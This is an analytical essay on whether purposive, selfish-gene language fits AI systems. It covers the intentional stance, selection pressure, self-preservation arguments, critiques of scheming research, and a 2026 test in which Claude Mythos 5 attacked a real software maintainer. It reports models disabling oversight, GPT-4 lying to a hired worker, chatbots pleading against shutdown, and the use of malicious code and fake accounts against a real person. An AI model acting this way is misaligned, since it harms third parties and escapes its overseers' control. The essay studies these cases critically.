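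## 2023 to 2026: whether the biological precedent applies to AI

Some writers have directly compared the way people talk about AI systems with the way Dawkins wrote about genes. In *From Self-Driving Cars to Selfish Genes* (2024), the education researcher Mishra describes a trial of Tesla's self-driving system. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car stopped, crept forward and waited before completing the turn. Mishra found it impossible to describe this without calling the car "cautious", and had the same trouble with a pet dog that seemed to be "deciding" whether to cross a road. According to Mishra, Dawkins was in a similar position, because he knew that genes want nothing, but explaining evolution without such shortcuts becomes painfully convoluted. People who write that a language model "wants" to help are using the same kind of shortcut.

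Mishra defends the practice, but uneasily. The shortcuts are useful, but they lead readers to credit models with motives and abilities the models may lack, and Mishra doubts that any number of caveats will prevent this. Companies make the problem worse by building the language into their products. When Mishra mentioned Dawkins to Claude, its reply began with "Ah yes", as if it remembered reading the books.

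The dog example shows a weakness in the comparison. Purposive words are as hard to avoid for the dog as for the car, but they may well be true of the dog, since experiments show that even rats can combine what they want with what they have learned. The difficulty of avoiding a word is therefore poor evidence about whether it is literally true.

### The intentional stance towards language models

Angelou (2024), in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, makes a stronger case, based on Dennett. Treating a hammer as having beliefs and desires would teach us nothing, because we can already predict what it will do from what it is for. The same goes for most software. But knowing that a language model consists of layers of numbers running on graphics cards hardly helps anyone predict its answer to a question, and no programmer wrote down the method it uses. Angelou concludes that we should treat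 it as having beliefs, which it gets from its training text, and a goal, which depends on the task. Dennett had similarly said that Martians clever enough to get here would have beliefs and desires in his sense, whatever was inside them.

The other stances can also be useful for predicting what a language model will do. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the pretraining objective that GPT-4 would decode a cipher more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely one. Someone who treated GPT-4 as a rational agent that knew the cipher would have expected no difference.

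Angelou also writes that, in a broader sense, a language model's goal is to model text, much as humans' goal is to reproduce. In this report's terms, both are closer to functions than goals. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing to pursue their goal.

In the comments, one reader also objected that models have "shocking gaps" in their understanding, where predictions based on the intentional stance fail. This objection is somewhat weaker now because models have improved a great deal since 2024. Another reader argued that Dennett did not think outward behaviour was all there is to explain, since he criticised behaviourism and expected explanations of intention to mention internal states.

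The most useful objection was that we take one intentional stance towards thermostats and another towards people, each with its own assumptions. If someone says that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm, nobody concludes that it can make long-term plans. So even if Angelou is right that we should take an intentional stance towards language models, we still have to find out which one. We expect a person who wants to finish a job to mind being interrupted and to remember the job tomorrow, but a model that "wants" to finish a job may do neither.

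### Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a much bolder claim. He argues that competition will shape AI systems as it shaped animals, and that the most influential systems will therefore be selfish. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Individuals vary.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
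3. Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, they reuse designs and data from old systems in new ones, and customers prefer some systems to others. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

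Like Dawkins, Hendrycks defines "selfish" by behaviour. A selfish system spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to systems that automate a job and leave people unemployed, even if the systems have no concept of a human being.

Hendrycks also makes a slip much like Dawkins's. He concludes that the most influential systems will be selfish, and in his introduction he restates this as "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That doesn't follow from his definition of selfishness. Selfish genes can produce devoted mothers, and a system might spread at its rivals' expense because it cooperates well with its users.

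Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

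Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. He thinks companies under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it matters little whether we call this artificial or natural selection. One of his examples is an AI system that pleads with people not to turn it off, making some of them reluctant to do so. A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose half of all chatbots plead. Each year, people keep 90 per cent of the pleading chatbots and 60 per cent of the others, and copies of the survivors replace the rest in proportion. The pleading chatbots make up 60 per cent of the total after one year and about 88 per cent after five. But if developers also withdraw half of the pleading chatbots every year, only 45 per cent of them survive each year, and their share falls to about 43 per cent after one year and 19 per cent after five.

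Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the people doing the selecting notice the trait and have a reason to remove it. Boudry and Friederich are fairly optimistic that they will. They point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They admit that AI has many more uses than aircraft do and that its workings are harder to understand, but they add that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

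A clever system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich point out that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, since the system would have to be selfish already to want to hide it. But a trait can also survive because customers like it. If people prefer a chatbot that makes them dependent on it, competition could favour that trait without any concealment. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and armies may want lethal machines.

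Like their opponents, Boudry and Friederich expect that selfish AI systems would win if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. In his 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry repeated that selection works as well in computers as in living things.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that talking about selfish replicators is most helpful when nobody is doing the choosing. Saying that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears isn't strictly wrong, but it is pointless, because we already know that breeders chose dogs they found cute. This seems a good rule for AI too, though training often preserves traits that developers didn't choose, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

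### Whether a goal needs a stake in survival

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that genes have a better claim to interests than language models do. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, and neither do its genes. But the genes have "interests" in the sense that how common they become depends on whether the deception works. The future propagation of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it deceives the person it is talking to. So Boudry thinks a model can produce the appearance of deception, but not deception that serves any goal of its own.

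The first problem with the argument is that it treats the moth and the model differently. If a collector keeps a moth in a jar until it dies, its wings can no longer help spread its genes, but they are still deceptive because such wings helped its ancestors spread theirs. If a history of selection is enough for the moth, a model's training should count as well. If human raters kept rewarding confident but false answers, training would have favoured misleading people, whatever happened to the model afterwards. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. But biological selection can also be described as acting on genes, which are not whole animals.

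The second problem is that having goals doesn't require a present stake in reproduction. A neutered dog wants its dinner even though it can't have puppies. Boudry could answer that the dog inherited its appetite from ancestors that did breed. That is true, but explaining where the goal came from doesn't explain what makes it a goal.

Boudry's argument works better against the narrower claim that we can expect language models to try to preserve themselves because animals do. Animals fear death because their ancestors survived long enough to breed, and language models have no such history. Boudry adds that a model does nothing unless someone asks it something. This suggests that it has no goals between requests, but doesn't rule out goals while it is working on a request. One reader objected that AI agents already pursue goals for an hour or so at a time, and that this period keeps getting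 longer.

Boudry also discusses an exchange about whether AI systems have "drives". Séb Krier of Google had objected to the assumption that advanced AI must be a unitary entity with drives of its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended such language, saying that people who build the systems find it "useful and predictive". The group took the assumption to be that there would be only one AI system, but Boudry thinks Krier meant the assumption that each system would have a coherent set of goals. On that reading, Krier was questioning what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which researchers could investigate with measures of goal-directedness.

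The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo also links wanting to survival, but his argument is about how a system maintains itself rather than how it reproduces. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that an AI system would care about surviving only if it had something like a body, with interdependent parts that would fall apart if it acted badly. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't practise but overheats when it practises too much, and so might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. A language model has nothing like this at stake, because its output doesn't affect whether it holds together.

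Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that a survival instinct isn't necessary, because any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to fetch you a coffee, she said, doesn't first try to acquire all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

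Hinton and Di Paolo seem to be describing different things. Di Paolo describes a system that cares about its survival for its own sake, while Hinton describes one that protects itself as a means to something else. A delivery robot could avoid a cliff because falling would stop it from making deliveries, without caring about itself in Di Paolo's sense. Mitchell is right that people don't take over the world to get coffee, but they do protect themselves on the way, for example by looking before they cross the road. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given AI system would go to protect its ability to finish a task.

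### Signing apes and missing prompts

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought that apes were learning language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, fear that research on AI "scheming" is repeating the mistakes of the ape-language research of that period. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have.

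"Lessons from a Chimp" identifies four things that went wrong in the ape research. The claim that apes could learn language was so exciting that it produced a cycle of hype. Researchers were attached to their animals and wanted the claim to be true. They relied on impressive anecdotes instead of counting and comparing, and they never spelled out what a duller explanation would predict. The psychologist Herbert Terrace instead recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

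Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in some AI experiments. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable a mechanism for overseeing it. Models sometimes disabled the mechanism, but it is unclear how much this shows about what they would do without such an instruction.

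Quanta Magazine traces a popular story in which GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a false name and a credit card. OpenAI's published account left this out, and people who retell the story tend to do the same, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari did on television.

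The complaint is fair, but the instructions explain less than the magazine suggests. They explain why GPT-4 was trying to hire someone, but not why it lied about its eyesight, which nobody had told it to do. The magazine answers that this was simply a likely excuse, given how much people have written online about such puzzles and poor eyesight. That may well be how GPT-4 came up with it, but the excuse was still false and still helped complete the task.

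Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme, because reward often fails to capture what developers want, training text contains many human schemes, and models already set themselves intermediate steps nobody asked for. Their comparison with ape-language research has a limit that they don't discuss. Terrace argued that the chimpanzee Nim kept signing until he got the orange. He denied that Nim had grammar but took for granted that Nim wanted the orange. The ape researchers over-attributed a particular ability, but sceptics can also attribute too little, as they did with the detours of the spider *Portia*.

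### Two ways in which models differ from genes

Unlike genes, chatbots produce purposive language about themselves. A biologist who writes that a gene "wants" to spread has chosen the word and can explain it in other terms if asked. But when a chatbot writes "I want to help you", the words come from the system whose purposes are in question, and there is no author to ask what they mean.

Chatbots write "I want", which makes it easier to attribute goals to them, but this adds little evidence that they have goals because they learned the phrase from people. Mitchell points out that nobody worries that Sora, a system that generates videos, is anxious about being switched off before it finishes. She thinks we worry about chatbots because they use language so well.

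In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica summarises the philosopher Keith Frankish's argument that people's other behaviour backs up what they say, while a model's words lack that support. Someone who claims to be thirsty, for instance, usually gets a drink. Frankish would attribute to a chatbot only the desire to play the game of human conversation, so he thinks it was a mistake to give a retired model its own blog because it had asked for one. His argument is persuasive for systems that only chat, but an agent that edits files and sends messages also acts, so we can check whether its actions match its words.

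A model's words can also affect what happens to it. Hendrycks observes that a chatbot may stay in use longer if its output includes requests not to be turned off, whether or not it feels anything. By contrast, a gene does not benefit when biologists call it selfish.

The other difference is that people disagree about whether language models have experiences, while nobody thinks genes do. In the comments on Jessica's post, one reader could not see how manipulating voltages on a chip could lead to agony or pleasure. Another asked whether anyone could see how chemicals and electric charges in neurons do so. The first reader admitted he couldn't, but he was still more willing to believe that a mouse has such feelings than that a chip does.

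Someone who writes that "the model wants to finish" therefore needs to say whether the claim is about feelings, as Dawkins required for the selfish elephant but not for the selfish gene. The writer doesn't have to settle whether models are conscious, because claims about function and goals can be true either way.

### Four sentences about one attack

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and acted in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026),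 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

At first it was uncertain whether the model had realised that the maintainer was real, as AISI noted in an August technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This matters because an attack on someone the model took to be simulated would reveal little about its willingness to harm real people.

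In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulations and asked Mythos 5 what the test allowed. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

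"The model wanted to break into the project" could mean any of these:

- **Function:** The model makes such attacks because training rewarded it for completing tasks by whatever route worked.
- **Goal:** The attack was directed at getting the protected data.
- **Represented goal:** Something inside the model stood for getting the data and helped to produce the attack.
- **Conscious intent:** The model consciously and deliberately set out to harm the maintainer.

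The replays show what the finished model does, not how it learned to do it, so they can't test the claim about function. That claim is plausible, since developers often reward models for completing long tasks. But the model could also have learned the pattern in pretraining, because people have written a lot about such attacks. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need training records or copies of the model from earlier stages.

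The replays are the strongest evidence for the goal sentence. They show that the attack was repeatable and didn't depend on the model's answering that nobody real would suffer. In the original incident the model also showed persistence in Nagel's sense, using fake accounts to overcome the maintainer's refusal or delay. If avoiding harm to real people was among the model's goals, it was often too weak to stop the attack. But the results don't show exactly what the model's goal was. It might have been to get the data, complete the test or satisfy the testers. Researchers could narrow this down by letting the model find the data halfway through an attack and seeing whether it stops.

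The evidence for the represented-goal sentence is only indirect. The instructions mentioned the data, and the model could hardly have worked on the task without registering them in some form. It is less clear that this guided each step of the attack, since the model might have followed a familiar sequence once it had begun. Its written reasoning is some evidence, but the replays show that such reasoning can be a poor guide to why the model acts. A better test would be to alter the model's internal activity and check whether the attack changes. Researchers ran a similar test on Othello-GPT.

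Nothing in the replays supports the conscious-intent sentence, and experiments of this kind could not establish it. Even the weaker claim that the model knowingly harmed people is hard to assess. If a person admitted that an action would hurt someone, then did it while insisting that the victim was imaginary, we would suspect lying or self-deception. Both explanations assume a single mind that knows the truth, but the model's answer to the researchers' question and its reasoning during the attack may come from processes that don't share one settled belief.

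Anthropic's own choice of words shows how easily these claims are confused. In a report on other incidents, in which Claude models acted on the real internet during tests, Anthropic accuses the models of "recklessness", which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. That definition doesn't include awareness of risk. But when we call a driver reckless, we usually mean that the driver knew of the danger and carried on. Many readers will assume the same about the models, which is why Midgley would have recommended a different word.

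Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. However, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence that something is wrong with a model, even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This advice is sensible whether or not the model has any conscious intent, because a maintainer who receives malicious code is in the same danger either way.
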